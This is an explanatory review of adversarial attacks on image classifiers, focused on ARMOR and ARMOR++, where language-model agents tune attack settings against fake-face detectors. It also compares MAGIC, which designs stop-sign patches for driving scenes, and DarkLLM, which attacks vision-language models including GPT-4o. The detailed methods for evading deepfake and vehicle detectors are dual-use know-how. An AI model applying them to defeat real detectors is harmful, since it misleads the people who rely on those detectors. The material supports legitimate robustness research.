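# Language-model agents that adjust attack settings during an attack on an image classifier

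## How attacks on image classifiers work and what can be adjusted

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as cat or dog, or real face or computer-generated face. A classifier can be very accurate on ordinary pictures and still be fooled by small, carefully calculated changes to the pixels. It may then give a wrong answer with high confidence, while a human viewer notices no change in the picture. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example and the procedure that computes it an attack. They run attacks both to learn what a hostile person could do to a working system and to measure how robust a classifier is.

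An attack is a search whose settings include the size of each step, the number of steps, the objective to maximise and the starting point. These settings are called attack hyperparameters, and researchers usually choose them before the attack starts. Lee, Korgialas and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, proposed letting a large language model revise some of them based on how the attack is going. It is still unclear whether this works better than simpler ways of adjusting the settings, because nearly all the direct evidence comes from one research group.

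### What counts as a successful attack

To a computer, a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, one for each red, green and blue value, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The classifier turns this list into one score per category and answers with the category that scores highest. In the notation of Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, let $g_1, \dots, g_K$ be the scores and $x$ a picture that the classifier correctly assigns to class $c$. Then another valid picture $z$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if

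$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c \quad\text{and}\quad d(x, z) \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between two pictures, and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The usual distance is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single value in the list. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$, each colour value may change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that such budgets match real threats poorly. They defend them by arguing that a classifier that fails under such a narrow limit will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

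Unlike the step size, the budget is part of the rules of the test. A larger budget leads to more successes, however badly the attack searches. Carlini and colleagues point out that at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Comparing two attacks therefore shows how well they search only if both work within the same budget.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the whole network and can compute gradients, which show how the output would change if each pixel value changed slightly. In the black-box setting, the attacker lacks this access. Some black-box attacks repeatedly send pictures to the target and use the scores it returns, or only its answers. Each submission is called a query, and Carlini and colleagues consider it not unusual for an attack of this type to use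 more than 100,000 queries. Other black-box attacks never query the target. The attacker instead attacks a model of their own, called a surrogate, and hopes that the result also fools the target. An attack that does so is said to transfer.

An attack that fools one classifier often fails on another. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports a benchmark in which a standard iterative attack on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, succeeded on 99.6% of pictures. The same altered pictures fooled ViT, a transformer that processes an image as a series of patches, only 7.5% of the time. A cruder attack that takes one large step succeeded less often on ResNet-50 (49.2%) but more often on ViT (11.9%). A setting that raises success on the surrogate, the model used to build the attack, can therefore lower success on the intended target.

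Two figures summarise an attack's results over many pictures. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of pictures for which the attack makes the classifier wrong, and robust accuracy is the share that the classifier still gets right after the attack. If a classifier gets 940 of 1,000 pictures right and an attack then flips 400 of those, robust accuracy is 54%. The success rate is about 43% if one counts only the 940 pictures that the classifier originally got right, and 46% under the formula in *ARMOR*, which counts every wrong answer among the 1,000. The gap between the two success rates is small here but grows when the classifier makes more mistakes before the attack.

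Robust accuracy is defined over all permitted changes to a picture, but an attack tries only some of them. A better search might have flipped many of the 540 surviving pictures, so the true robust accuracy is equal to or lower than the measured one. A badly tuned attack therefore makes a classifier look safer than it is.

Some authors also score how visible the changes are. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two pictures and equals 1 when they are identical. Lee and colleagues set a minimum SSIM that the altered picture should reach. They also weight each success by its SSIM, so a success at SSIM 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a success in their weighted success rate.

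### Projected gradient descent

The attack that most others start from is projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard. It needs a loss $L$, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class $y$. Each step is

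$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y))\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows, for each pixel value, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. The attack uses only the gradient's sign and moves every value by the same amount, the step size $\alpha$, in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then pulls back any value that has left the permitted range (the "ε-ball" around the original). For example, if a value began at 120 and the budget is 8, it must stay between 112 and 128, so the projection returns a value of 129 to 128. The attack then repeats these steps with a new gradient computed on the changed picture. With a single step of size $\varepsilon$, the procedure reduces to an older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

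PGD is still commonly used. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as the standard benchmark attack, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) relies on both PGD and its later, self-adjusting versions.

The formula doesn't specify several settings, including the step size $\alpha$ and the number of steps $T$. These two have to suit each other, since $T$ steps can change a pixel value by at most $T\alpha$. Wang and colleagues use ten steps of 1.6/255 for a budget of 16/255, which is just enough to reach the limit if every step goes in the same direction. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, uses 20 steps of a quarter of the budget each, for a total of five times the budget, which leaves plenty of room to change direction.

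A badly chosen setting can seriously weaken an attack. On tabular cybersecurity data, *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) found that PGD with the conventional step size of 0.01 was weaker than one-step FGSM, and became stronger than FGSM only when the step size reached 0.05. Carlini and colleagues treat an iterative attack that loses to a single-step attack as a sign that something is wrong with the iterative attack, and in this case the problem was the step size.

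The attacker also chooses where to start and how many times. PGD can start at the original picture or at a random point inside the budget, and it can restart from several random points and keep the result that is worst for the classifier. Durgule uses three restarts, while Carlini and colleagues report that at least ten starting points have proved effective. It is uncertain how much restarts help. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five pictures from the MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) collections. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This suggested that PGD was already close to the best result a gradient-based attack could reach, and that better settings would improve it little. But Croce and Hein later found that, on several models including a robust one from Mądry's group, fixed-step PGD levelled off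 below what a self-adjusting version reached.

The loss is open too. Cross-entropy has a known weakness: when the network is almost certain of its answer, the gradient can shrink until the computer rounds it to zero, and then no step size helps. Other attacks combine two aims in one loss and need a weight to balance them. The Carlini–Wagner attack, for instance, looks for the smallest change that works by minimising

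$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + C \cdot f(x+\delta),$$

where $\delta$ is the change and $f$ is a penalty that applies until the classifier gives the wrong answer. If $C$ is too small the attack fails, and if it is too large the change is bigger than necessary. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, looked at which $C$ worked best for individual MNIST digits. The values ran from $2^{-11}$ to $2^{5}$, a factor of about 65,000 between the extremes. No single value can suit all those pictures, and this is as plain a reason as any for adjusting settings picture by picture.

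### Fixed schedules and closed loops

There are broadly three ways to set a step size over the course of an attack. The attacker can hold it constant,

$$\alpha_k = \alpha_0,$$

or let it shrink according to a plan,

$$\alpha_k = \alpha_0 \cdot \gamma^k \quad\text{with } 0 < \gamma < 1,$$

or make it depend on what has happened so far. Write $\varphi_k$ for all the settings in force at step $k$, and $h_k$ for the history up to that point: the settings already tried and the measurements that came back. Then a feedback rule is

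$$\varphi_{k+1} = \pi(h_k).$$

The function $\pi$ is the controller. It may be a one-line formula, an optimiser, a trained policy, or a language model that reads the history as text.

Constant and decaying step sizes are both fixed schedules, because anyone could write down the whole sequence before seeing the picture. An attack with a feedback rule is a closed loop, so it can use quite different settings on two pictures. Researchers on evolutionary algorithms have made this distinction since 1999, as *Theory of Parameter Control for Discrete Black-Box Optimization* (2018) recounts. They traditionally call planned changes "deterministic", but "scheduled" or "feedback-free" would be more accurate, since a plan may include random draws. *Learning Heuristic Selection with Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2020) describes the general form as a policy based on the time step, the state of the algorithm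 and the problem at hand. A schedule is a policy that depends only on the time step, so the best possible closed loop can never be worse than the best possible schedule, although a good closed loop may be hard to find.

A toy example shows what feedback can do. Suppose the attack can push a picture in one direction only, by a distance $\delta$ in units of 1/255, with a budget of 8. Let the margin, the wrong class's score minus the right one's, be

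$$m(\delta) = 0.75 - |\delta - 5|.$$

The classifier errs where the margin is positive, between 4.25 and 5.75. An attack that starts at 0 and maximises the margin with a constant step of 3 moves to 3 and then to 6. Because 6 is past the peak, the gradient changes sign and the attack returns to 3. It then alternates between 3 and 6 indefinitely, jumping over the vulnerable region each time, and the evaluator records the picture as robust. If the region ran from 3.5 to 6.5, the attack would alternate across a single decision boundary, failing at 3 and succeeding at 6, and the verdict would depend on whether the number of steps was odd or even.

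With an added rule, the attack returns to the best point so far and halves the step whenever a step fails to raise the margin. The attack moves to 3, then to 6, then back to 3, where the margin is lower than at 6. It returns to 6, halves the step to 1.5 and moves to 4.5, where the classifier is wrong.

For a second picture, suppose the peak is at 7 instead of 5. Every policy starts with a step of 3, and the table gives the step at which each one first succeeds.

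| Step-size policy | Peak at 5 | Peak at 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | never | never |
| Preset decay, γ = 0.5 | step 2 | never |
| Preset decay, γ = 0.9 | step 2 | step 7 |
| Halve when the margin fails to rise | step 4 | step 4 |

The fast decay beats the feedback rule on one picture but can never succeed on the other, because its steps add up to at most 6 and the vulnerable region begins at 6.25. The slower decay succeeds on both. Feedback helps here because the attacker doesn't need to know in advance where the peak is. An attacker who tries a few schedules and keeps a good one can get much of the same benefit, so beating one badly chosen constant is only weak evidence for a closed loop's value.

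Real attacks do oscillate like this. In *Attention Hijacking* (2026), which targeted a vision-language model rather than a classifier, the loss under fixed-step PGD began to swing after 100 to 200 steps, and the attack alternated between success and failure. Shrinking the step size during the run stabilized the attack. The comparison covers only five samples, and it supports using smaller steps late in a run more than it supports using feedback, since a preset decay also shrinks the step.

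A controller's performance depends on its measurements, which during a PGD run can include the loss, the step at which the classifier first errs, and the similarity between successive gradients, where negative values indicate oscillation. Durgule recorded all of these for small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, using 3,000 pictures per network. Two networks with quite different robustness had similar average loss curves and gradient similarity, but differed in the step of first failure. Durgule was studying whether the signals reveal robustness, not whether they help steer an attack, but the result is a reason not to assume that a longer history is more informative.

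### When the adjustment happens, and two meanings of "adaptive"

Settings can change on three time scales. The fastest is within a single run, between one gradient step and the next. The attack by Rony and colleagues multiplies the permitted size of the change by $1+\gamma$ if the current picture does not yet fool the classifier, and by $1-\gamma$ if it does. The size then oscillates around the value needed to cross the decision boundary. Each pair of opposite moves multiplies the size by $1-\gamma^2$, which shrinks it slightly and helps the attack approach the smallest change that fools the classifier.

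Settings can also be adjusted more slowly, between runs on the same picture. The Carlini–Wagner attack finds its weight $C$ this way, by running to the end, checking the result and trying another value. ARMOR's settings are also "tuned between but not within runs". Both are closed loops, because earlier results on a picture affect later steps in the attack on it. The slowest method is to tune once per model or dataset, where someone tries several settings on a sample of pictures and uses the best ones for the rest, so each of those pictures gets a fixed schedule.

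The time scale of adjustment determines how many decisions a controller makes and which problems it can correct. With 1,000 pictures, three runs per picture and 20 steps per run, a controller that acts at every step makes 60,000 decisions, while one that acts between runs makes 2,000. Tuning once per model takes one decision, though reaching it may require many trials. If the step size needs to fall halfway through a run, a controller that acts only between runs can't make that change. It can only choose a better compromise, a single step size for the whole of the next run.

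The word "adaptive" causes confusion in this literature because optimisation and computer security researchers use it differently. In optimisation, an adaptive method responds to feedback from its own progress. In computer security, an adaptive attack is designed to get round a particular defence; Carlini and colleagues write that it "adapts to what the defender has done". An attack can be adaptive in only one of these senses. The halving rule in the toy example responds to feedback but uses no knowledge of any defence. A researcher may instead notice that a defence blocks gradients with a filter, replace the filter with a stand-in when computing them, and then run plain PGD with a constant step. "Closed loop" is the safer term for responding to feedback, and "defence-specific adaptive attack" for an attack built around one defence.

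### Three views of what matters

Lee and colleagues argue that a language model should steer the attack, because it can read the record of earlier attempts and change the settings when progress stalls. Existing attack suites, in their view, run a fixed sequence of methods regardless of what the picture shows. *ARMOR++* (Korgialas, Lee and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, extends the idea to attacks that never query their target. Both systems attack detectors of computer-generated faces.

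Another view is that numerical feedback or search is already enough to adjust attack settings. Croce and Hein wrote in 2020 that ordinary PGD is "unaware of the trend" of its own progress. They addressed this with a short arithmetic rule, which became part of the widely used test suite AutoAttack. Their work sets the standard that a language model would have to beat, although nobody had yet proposed using language models for this purpose.

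Some security researchers think an attack's settings matter little compared with designing the attack for the particular defence. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that seven of nine recent defences seemed strong because their gradients were unusable, and they judged the choice of optimiser "far less important" than using an iterative attack at all. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen more defences and concluded that designing such attacks cannot be automated.

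## A language model as controller: how ARMOR works

One reason to put a language model in charge of an attack is that the attacks in automatic suites such as AutoAttack don't share results. Some adjust their own step size, but Lee and colleagues point out that, without this sharing, each attack is no more effective in the suite than it would be alone. When every attack stalls on an image, the suite counts the image as robust and moves on to the next.

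The suite also makes no use of what the picture shows. This could matter for detectors of fake faces, which rely on weak, local traces of the image generator. Korgialas and colleagues give blended edges around a face and irregular fine texture as examples. If these traces are confined to a few places, a change there should have more effect than the same change elsewhere. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, can identify such places.

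A description of the picture helps most when the attack must transfer to a different network. The gradient shows, pixel by pixel, where a change would affect the answer, but only for the network that supplies the gradient. To fool a different network, an attacker needs to know which parts of the picture matter to detectors in general, and a visible flaw in the skin is something any detector can use. A description adds little when the attacker has the target network itself and can use its gradient.

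A language model could also help with the tuning. ARMOR's three attacks have nine adjustable settings between them, with different meanings and scales, so a rule that halves the step size when the loss stops rising doesn't help decide how smooth a geometric distortion should be. A person tuning by hand would look at the last few attempts and, if the distortion fooled the surrogates but spoiled the picture, make it smoother. A language model may be able to do the same, since its training text includes explanations of what these settings do. This background knowledge is most useful when there are few attempts to learn from, because an optimiser without it needs many trials to explore nine dimensions. That is probably the best reason to expect a language model to outperform an ordinary optimiser here, though Lee and colleagues don't make this argument.

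### The limits and the three attacks

ARMOR attacks detectors that label a picture of a face as real or fake. All the test pictures are fake, so the attack always aims for the label "real", written $t$ in the formulas. The attacker wants to fool a transformer, ViT-B/16, and uses two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, as surrogates. Lee and colleagues report that ARMOR fooled ViT-B/16 on 39.6% of the pictures, about twice the rate of the next-best attack.

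The attack opens with a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, writing a report on the picture. A language model called the conductor (Qwen3, which like the vision-language model has 32 billion parameters) reads this report together with the detectors' answers on the unaltered picture. It then chooses the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ and the lowest acceptable SSIM, $\tau$. The task is now to find the change $\delta$ that solves

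$$\max_{\delta}\; p_{\text{bb}}(t \mid x+\delta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\text{ and }\; \text{SSIM}(x, x+\delta) \ge \tau,$$

where $p_{\text{bb}}$ is the target's confidence that the picture is real. ARMOR has no gradients for the target, so it works with the average confidence of the two surrogates instead, $\bar p_{\text{surr}}$.

Three attacks then run in parallel, and each produces one candidate change. Lee and colleagues chose attacks that alter a picture in very different ways, reasoning that the results transfer differently between architectures.

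The Carlini–Wagner attack changes nearly every pixel a little. ARMOR's version minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot L_{\text{CE}}(x+\delta, t)$$

by gradient steps of size $\eta$, and clips the change to the budget after each step. In the original attack, the penalty disappears once the classifier gives the wrong answer. The cross-entropy $L_{\text{CE}}$ shrinks but never quite disappears, so this version goes on pushing the surrogates towards "real" after they have already given way.

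The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes only a few pixels. For a pair of pixel values, let $A$ be the effect of raising both on the score for "real", and $B$ the effect on the score for "fake". Among the pairs with $A>0$ and $B<0$, the attack picks the one with the largest $-AB$ and moves both values by a fixed step. For example, it prefers a pair with $A=0.4$ and $B=-0.3$, where the product is 0.12, to a pair with $A=0.6$ and $B=-0.1$, where it is 0.06. The product favours pairs that raise the "real" score and lower the "fake" score by similar amounts over pairs that do only one of these well.

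The spatially transformed attack (STA) moves pixels instead of recolouring them. It looks for a field $f$ of small displacements that minimises

$$L_{\text{CE}}(\mathcal{W}(x; f), t) + \theta \cdot L_{\text{flow}}(f).$$

Here $\mathcal{W}(x;f)$ is the warped picture, and $L_{\text{flow}}$ is large when neighbouring pixels move in different directions. A high $\theta$ therefore gives a smooth warp, as if the picture were printed on slightly stretched rubber.

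The warp is poorly suited to a limit on how much each pixel value can change. Shifting a dark hairline by one pixel across pale skin can change the values along it by 100 or more on a scale of 0 to 255. ARMOR then clips those changes to the limit, perhaps 8, which leaves little more than a faint outline along the edges. Korgialas and colleagues concede that clipping can degrade the warp, but they clip it anyway so that every attack has the same limit.

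The language model can adjust $c$ and $\eta$ for Carlini–Wagner, a step $\alpha$ and a count $k$ for JSMA, and five settings for the warp: $\gamma$, $T_{\text{sta}}$, $S_{\min}$, $S_{\max}$ and $\theta$. Lee and colleagues explain only $\theta$ of the five warp settings. The corresponding settings in ARMOR++ are clearer. They are a step size, a number of steps, the smoothness weight and the maximum distance any pixel may move, which is two pixels by default.

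### Blending the results

ARMOR doesn't simply pick the best of the three candidates. A component called the mixer combines them with weights $w_1, w_2, w_3$ that are never negative and add up to one:

$$\delta_{\text{mix}}(w) = \sum_{m=1}^{3} w_m \delta_m, \qquad x_{\text{master}}(w) = \Pi_{[0,1]}\big(x + \Pi_{\infty,\varepsilon}(\delta_{\text{mix}}(w))\big).$$

The two projections keep the change within the budget and the pixel values between 0 and 1. If the three attacks change a pixel value by +8, 0 and −4, and the weights are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the blend changes it by +2.8.

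Averaging the outputs of different attacks is a sensible thing to try when an attack has to transfer between detectors, though it doesn't require a language model. On a single detector, averaging may well weaken the attack. If the detector's scores changed in exact proportion to the pixels, no blend could beat the best of its ingredients. But under the same assumption, a blend can fool two detectors even when each attack alone fools only one. A fake image fools a detector when its margin, the score for "real" minus the score for "fake", is positive. Suppose the warp leaves the margin at +3 on detector A and −1 on detector B, while JSMA leaves it at −1 on A and +3 on B. An equal blend then has a margin of +1 on both detectors and fools both.

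To choose the weights, the mixer maximises

$$S(w) = \lambda\, p_{\text{bb}}(t \mid x_{\text{master}}(w)) + (1-\lambda)\, \bar p_{\text{surr}}(t \mid x_{\text{master}}(w)) - \mu \max\big(0,\, \tau - \text{SSIM}(x, x_{\text{master}}(w))\big).$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the target relative to the surrogates, and $\mu$ sets how heavily the score penalizes an image that falls below the SSIM floor $\tau$. A blend above the floor incurs no penalty, so raising its SSIM further earns no reward. The search uses random hill climbing, which starts from some weights, makes small random changes to them, and keeps the new weights if the score rises.

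Lee and colleagues write that the attacker has no access to the target, but this is hard to reconcile with the scoring formula, which includes the target's confidence $p_{\text{bb}}$. An attacker can obtain that value only by querying the target, so ARMOR, as its algorithm describes it, is a query-based attack that also uses surrogates. Korgialas and colleagues, who include the same researchers, later listed the $p_{\text{bb}}$ term among ARMOR's limitations because it "weakens the no-query property", and removed it from ARMOR++.

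### Feedback and the stagnation rule

Once the mixer has produced the blend for round $k$, components called critics measure it and add three numbers to the shared history:

$$c^{(k)} = \big[\,p_{\text{bb}}(t \mid x^{(k)}_{\text{master}}),\;\; \bar p_{\text{surr}}(t \mid x^{(k)}_{\text{master}}),\;\; \text{SSIM}(x, x^{(k)}_{\text{master}})\,\big].$$

They stand for success on the target, success on the surrogates and visual quality. Another copy of the language model, the advisor, reads the history and proposes new settings for each attack.

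All three numbers describe the blended image, but the advisor has to tune the individual attacks. If quality drops, the advisor can't tell from these numbers whether the warp or the Carlini–Wagner attack is the cause. The history also includes the mixing weights and short hints from each attack, so the advisor has some other information to use. ARMOR++ addresses the problem more directly by recording the surrogates' confidence and loss, the SSIM and the size of the change separately for each attack.

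A further component, the strategist, watches for stagnation. It looks at the target's confidence $p_{\text{bb}}^{(i)}$ over the last $W$ rounds, the window $I_k$, and applies the rule

$$\Big(\max_{i\in I_k} p_{\text{bb}}^{(i)} < \kappa\Big) \wedge \Big(\max_{i\in I_k} p_{\text{bb}}^{(i)} - \min_{i\in I_k} p_{\text{bb}}^{(i)} < \varrho\Big) \;\Rightarrow\; \begin{cases}\tau \leftarrow \max(\tau_{\min},\, \tau-\Delta_\tau)\\ \varepsilon \leftarrow \min(\varepsilon_{\max},\, \varepsilon+\Delta_\varepsilon).\end{cases}$$

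If the best recent result is poor and the recent results hardly differ, the strategist allows larger pixel changes and less resemblance to the original image, within fixed limits.

In this example with invented numbers, the window covers three rounds, $\kappa$ is 0.5 and $\varrho$ is 0.05. The target's confidence in "real" has been 0.21, 0.23 and 0.24, so it still labels the picture fake. The highest value, 0.24, is below $\kappa$ and the spread, 0.03, is below $\varrho$, so the strategist raises $\varepsilon$ from 8/255 to 10/255 and lowers $\tau$ from 0.70 to 0.65. If the confidences had been 0.21, 0.28 and 0.34, the spread would have been 0.13, above $\varrho$, and the strategist would have left both limits unchanged.

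The lower floor alone can change which blend wins. The next table compares two invented blends, with $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\mu = 2$.

| | Fainter blend | Stronger blend |
|---|---|---|
| Target's confidence in "real" | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Surrogates' average confidence | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| SSIM | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Score with τ = 0.70 | 0.528 | 0.460 |
| Score with τ = 0.65 | 0.528 | 0.540 |

The stronger blend has a penalty of 0.08 at the old floor, which puts its score below the weaker one's. The new floor removes that penalty, so the stronger blend scores higher even though neither picture has changed.

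The rule measures spread and not direction, so a run of 0.34, 0.28 and 0.21 doesn't count as stagnation even though the attack is getting worse. After the first round, the window holds only one value, so the spread is zero. As the formula stands, any picture on which the target's confidence is then below $\kappa$ already counts as stagnated, and in the invented example the limits would have begun to loosen two rounds earlier. A programmer could easily make the strategist wait for a full window, but the published algorithm explicitly allows shorter ones.

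Loosening the limits also differs from tuning. The advisor adjusts how the attack searches by changing $c$ or $\theta$, whereas raising the budget, as the strategist does, changes the rules of the test. An evaluator who wants to know how well the search works has to distinguish between the two.

### Settings change between runs

In the same invented example, suppose the advisor finds that the warp is reducing visual quality too much and raises $\theta$ from 0.1 to 0.2. It also raises $c$ from 1 to 2, so that the Carlini–Wagner attack gives more weight to fooling the surrogates and less to keeping the change small. Both settings apply throughout the next round. Lee and colleagues run the Carlini–Wagner attack for 1,000 steps. If it starts to oscillate at step 300, the remaining 700 steps still use the same $\eta$, and the advisor receives only the result of the run.

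The language model can still correct a setting that was wrong for the whole run, such as a badly chosen $c$, which Rony and colleagues found to vary widely between pictures. Changing a setting during a run would require a schedule or feedback rule built into the attack, with the language model setting its parameters. ARMOR's description doesn't include one. The two kinds of control would be easy to combine, with a numerical rule acting at every step and a language model acting between runs, so the choice between them is less stark than the argument over "static" suites suggests.

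### Which decisions the language models make

Lee and colleagues call nearly every part of ARMOR an agent, but several of these agents apply fixed formulas. ARMOR++ keeps the same control loop, and Korgialas and colleagues explicitly distinguish the parts of it that apply fixed formulas from those that don't.

| Part | What it produces | How |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Report on the picture, map of promising regions | Vision-language model |
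| Conductor | Starting values for the limits, settings and weights | Language model |
| Attacks | One candidate change each | Numerical optimisation on the surrogates |
| Mixer | Weights of the blend | Random hill climbing |
| Critics | Measurements for the history | Fixed formulas |
| Strategist | Looser limits on stagnation | Threshold rule |
| Advisor | Next settings for each attack | Language model |

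Only the advisor acts as a language-model controller that responds to feedback. The analysis and the conductor run before any results exist, so their choices vary with the image but not with the attack's progress. The decision to escalate consists of two comparisons and some arithmetic.

A description in words can affect the pixels through the map of regions. ARMOR++ turns the map into weights between almost 0 and 1 and, in the Carlini–Wagner attack, multiplies the gradient by them. A pixel with weight 0.1 moves a tenth as far per step as it would with weight 1. This works only because the attack uses the size of the gradient. ARMOR++ also adds two attacks, one that randomly varies the picture's frequency content and one that shuffles and rotates blocks of it while computing gradients. Both use only the gradient's sign, which a positive weight can't change, and their update formulas don't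 include the map.

The advisor in ARMOR++ proposes increments, not new values:

$$\phi_m^{(k+1)} = \Pi_{\Phi_m}\big(\phi_m^{(k)} + \Delta\phi_m^{(k)}\big).$$

The projection $\Pi_{\Phi_m}$ pulls each setting of attack $m$ back into an allowed range, so the attack never runs with a nonsensical value such as a negative step size. ARMOR++ also keeps every candidate from every round and, at the end, returns the admissible one with the highest confidence from the surrogates, so a bad proposal can waste a round but can't displace a better result from an earlier one.

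The five attacks have 18 settings, and the advisor has four chances to revise them, because ARMOR++ runs for five rounds and the proposals after the fifth come too late to use. No optimiser could learn much about 18 dimensions from so few results, which supports the argument from background knowledge. A good deal must also depend on the starting values, which the conductor adapts to the picture from a default configuration that the researchers chose. The first round also matters because it is the only one in which each attack runs at full length. Later rounds start from the current blend and refine it with fewer steps.

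ARMOR++ also has published thresholds, which the original description of ARMOR lacks. The window is three rounds, $\kappa$ is 0.6 and $\varrho$ is 0.05. Each escalation raises the budget by 2/255, to a maximum of 16/255, and lowers the SSIM floor by 0.05, to a minimum of 0.5. An attack that starts at 8/255 can reach 14/255 by its fifth round.

Because ARMOR++ never queries the target, its strategist can't watch the target's confidence. It watches a score computed from the surrogates,

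$$Q = \bar p_{\text{surr}} - 0.5\,\frac{L_{\text{surr}}}{\log 2} - 5\max(0,\, \tau - \text{SSIM}),$$

where $L_{\text{surr}}$ is their average cross-entropy for the label "real". If the surrogates agree with one another and the picture is above the SSIM floor, $Q$ passes 0.6 when their confidence in "real" reaches about 0.78. With such a result in its window the strategist doesn't escalate, even if the target would still call the picture fake. Fooling the surrogates is the easy part of the task, and several older attacks do it on every picture. The stricter protocol makes ARMOR++ a more credible transfer attack, but it leaves the loop with no information about the difficulty that it exists to overcome. A language model reading the history is in the same position, since every number there comes from the surrogates or from the altered picture itself.

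### Language models with other jobs: MAGIC and DarkLLM

Apart from ARMOR++, no other 2026 system seems to have a language model tune the settings of an image attack while the attack runs. Two systems are similar enough to be worth comparing.

*MAGIC* (Xing, Chung and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to design printed patches for driving scenes. The patches are meant to look like abstract art to a person but make an object detector, the kind of program a self-driving car uses to find signs and vehicles, report a stop sign. An earlier method used an image generator to draw odd variants of stop signs, such as a blue square one. Xing and colleagues found that how well those earlier patches worked depended heavily on the surroundings. One patch was detected as a stop sign with a confidence of 0.80 in one scene and not at all in another.

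MAGIC divides the work among three agents. A generation agent writes a prompt for the image generator Stable Diffusion, which draws the patch. A deployment agent receives the street scene with its elements numbered and chooses the patch's position and size. A self-examination agent then checks that the detector's confidence in a stop sign detection reaches a set threshold, and that a separate language model, standing in for a human observer, gives the placement at least a minimum naturalness score. If either test fails, the self-examination agent identifies the cause, rewrites the instruction and starts another round.

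The feedback in this closed loop seems to matter. In one scene, patches from the generation agent alone succeeded an average of 3.3% of the time across three detectors. Adding the deployment agent raised this to 5.3%, while adding the check on the detector's response raised it to 45.0%. The full system reached 80.7%.

But a loop that stops when a patch fools the detector also gets more attempts than a single try, and the comparison doesn't include a version that just draws new patches until one works. On a detector called RT-DETR, the success rate in that scene rose from 6% to 56% with the check. Thirteen independent tries at 6% would succeed at least once about 55% of the time, without any reflection. Repeated attempts explain the results for another detector, YOLOv10, less easily, because none of the plain patches fooled it and 33% did with the check. The language model's advice probably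 contributes something there, though the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of repeated attempts.

Yet MAGIC's language models produce the adversarial object themselves, as PGD does in an ordinary attack, by deciding what the patch depicts and where it goes. They have no underlying attack algorithm whose step size or loss weight they could adjust. The patch's position and size could be called settings, but they describe the finished attack, not how to search for it. The patch is also in plain view, so the perturbation budget doesn't apply. Like ARMOR, MAGIC uses a language model to turn measurements into the next attempt.

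*DarkLLM* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model quite differently, training a small one, with about a billion parameters, to convert a written instruction into a perturbation. The instruction might be to make a segmentation model (one that outlines the objects in a picture) fail, or to make a chatbot describe the picture as something else. The language model's reply contains a special marker for the type of attack, and each type has its own generator network. The generator takes the language model's internal representation of the marker, a long list of numbers that encodes what the instruction asked for, along with some random noise, and turns them into a pattern to add to the picture.

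Sun and colleagues fix the perturbation budget by type of attack: 10/255 against segmentation models, 12/255 for attacks that aim to cause any error in a vision-language model, and 16/255 for those that aim to produce a particular wrong description. They also set the weights of the training losses in advance. The language model chooses among goals but does not control these settings. The attack does not run in a loop, because it ends once the generator has produced its pattern. Sun and colleagues instead used the errors of surrogate models to adjust both the language model and the generators earlier, during training.

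DarkLLM's generator doesn't take the picture as an input, so an instruction produces a pattern that the attacker can add to any picture. ARMOR's premise is that a good attack depends on the particular picture, and *DarkLLM* offers some indirect evidence on that point. In a test of targeted attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Sun and colleagues report a success rate of 67.7% for the better of two versions of DarkLLM and 86.0% for M-Attack, which optimises a new perturbation for each picture. Working on the individual picture helped in that test, but M-Attack did so with ordinary optimisation and no language model in control.

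A larger controller may help. Doubling DarkLLM's language model from one to two billion parameters raised the attack's success rate on five of the six commercial or open models tested, by 3 to 15 percentage points, and lowered it by 3 points on GPT-4.1. The language model let one system serve many goals, but it didn't make the attack stronger on image classification, the task closest to ARMOR's. DarkLLM's average success rate on that task was 76.5%, the same as that of X-Transfer, an earlier attack without a language model from which Sun and colleagues took the idea of training against many surrogates at once.

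## Attacks that adjust themselves by numerical rules

AutoAttack, a suite that Lee and colleagues call static, always runs the same four attacks in the same order. But two of those attacks adjust their step size according to their progress on the current image. They use a rule designed by Croce and Hein that needs only the loss at each step and a few comparisons. If such a simple rule already captures most of the benefit of feedback, a language model can add little.

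### Auto-PGD

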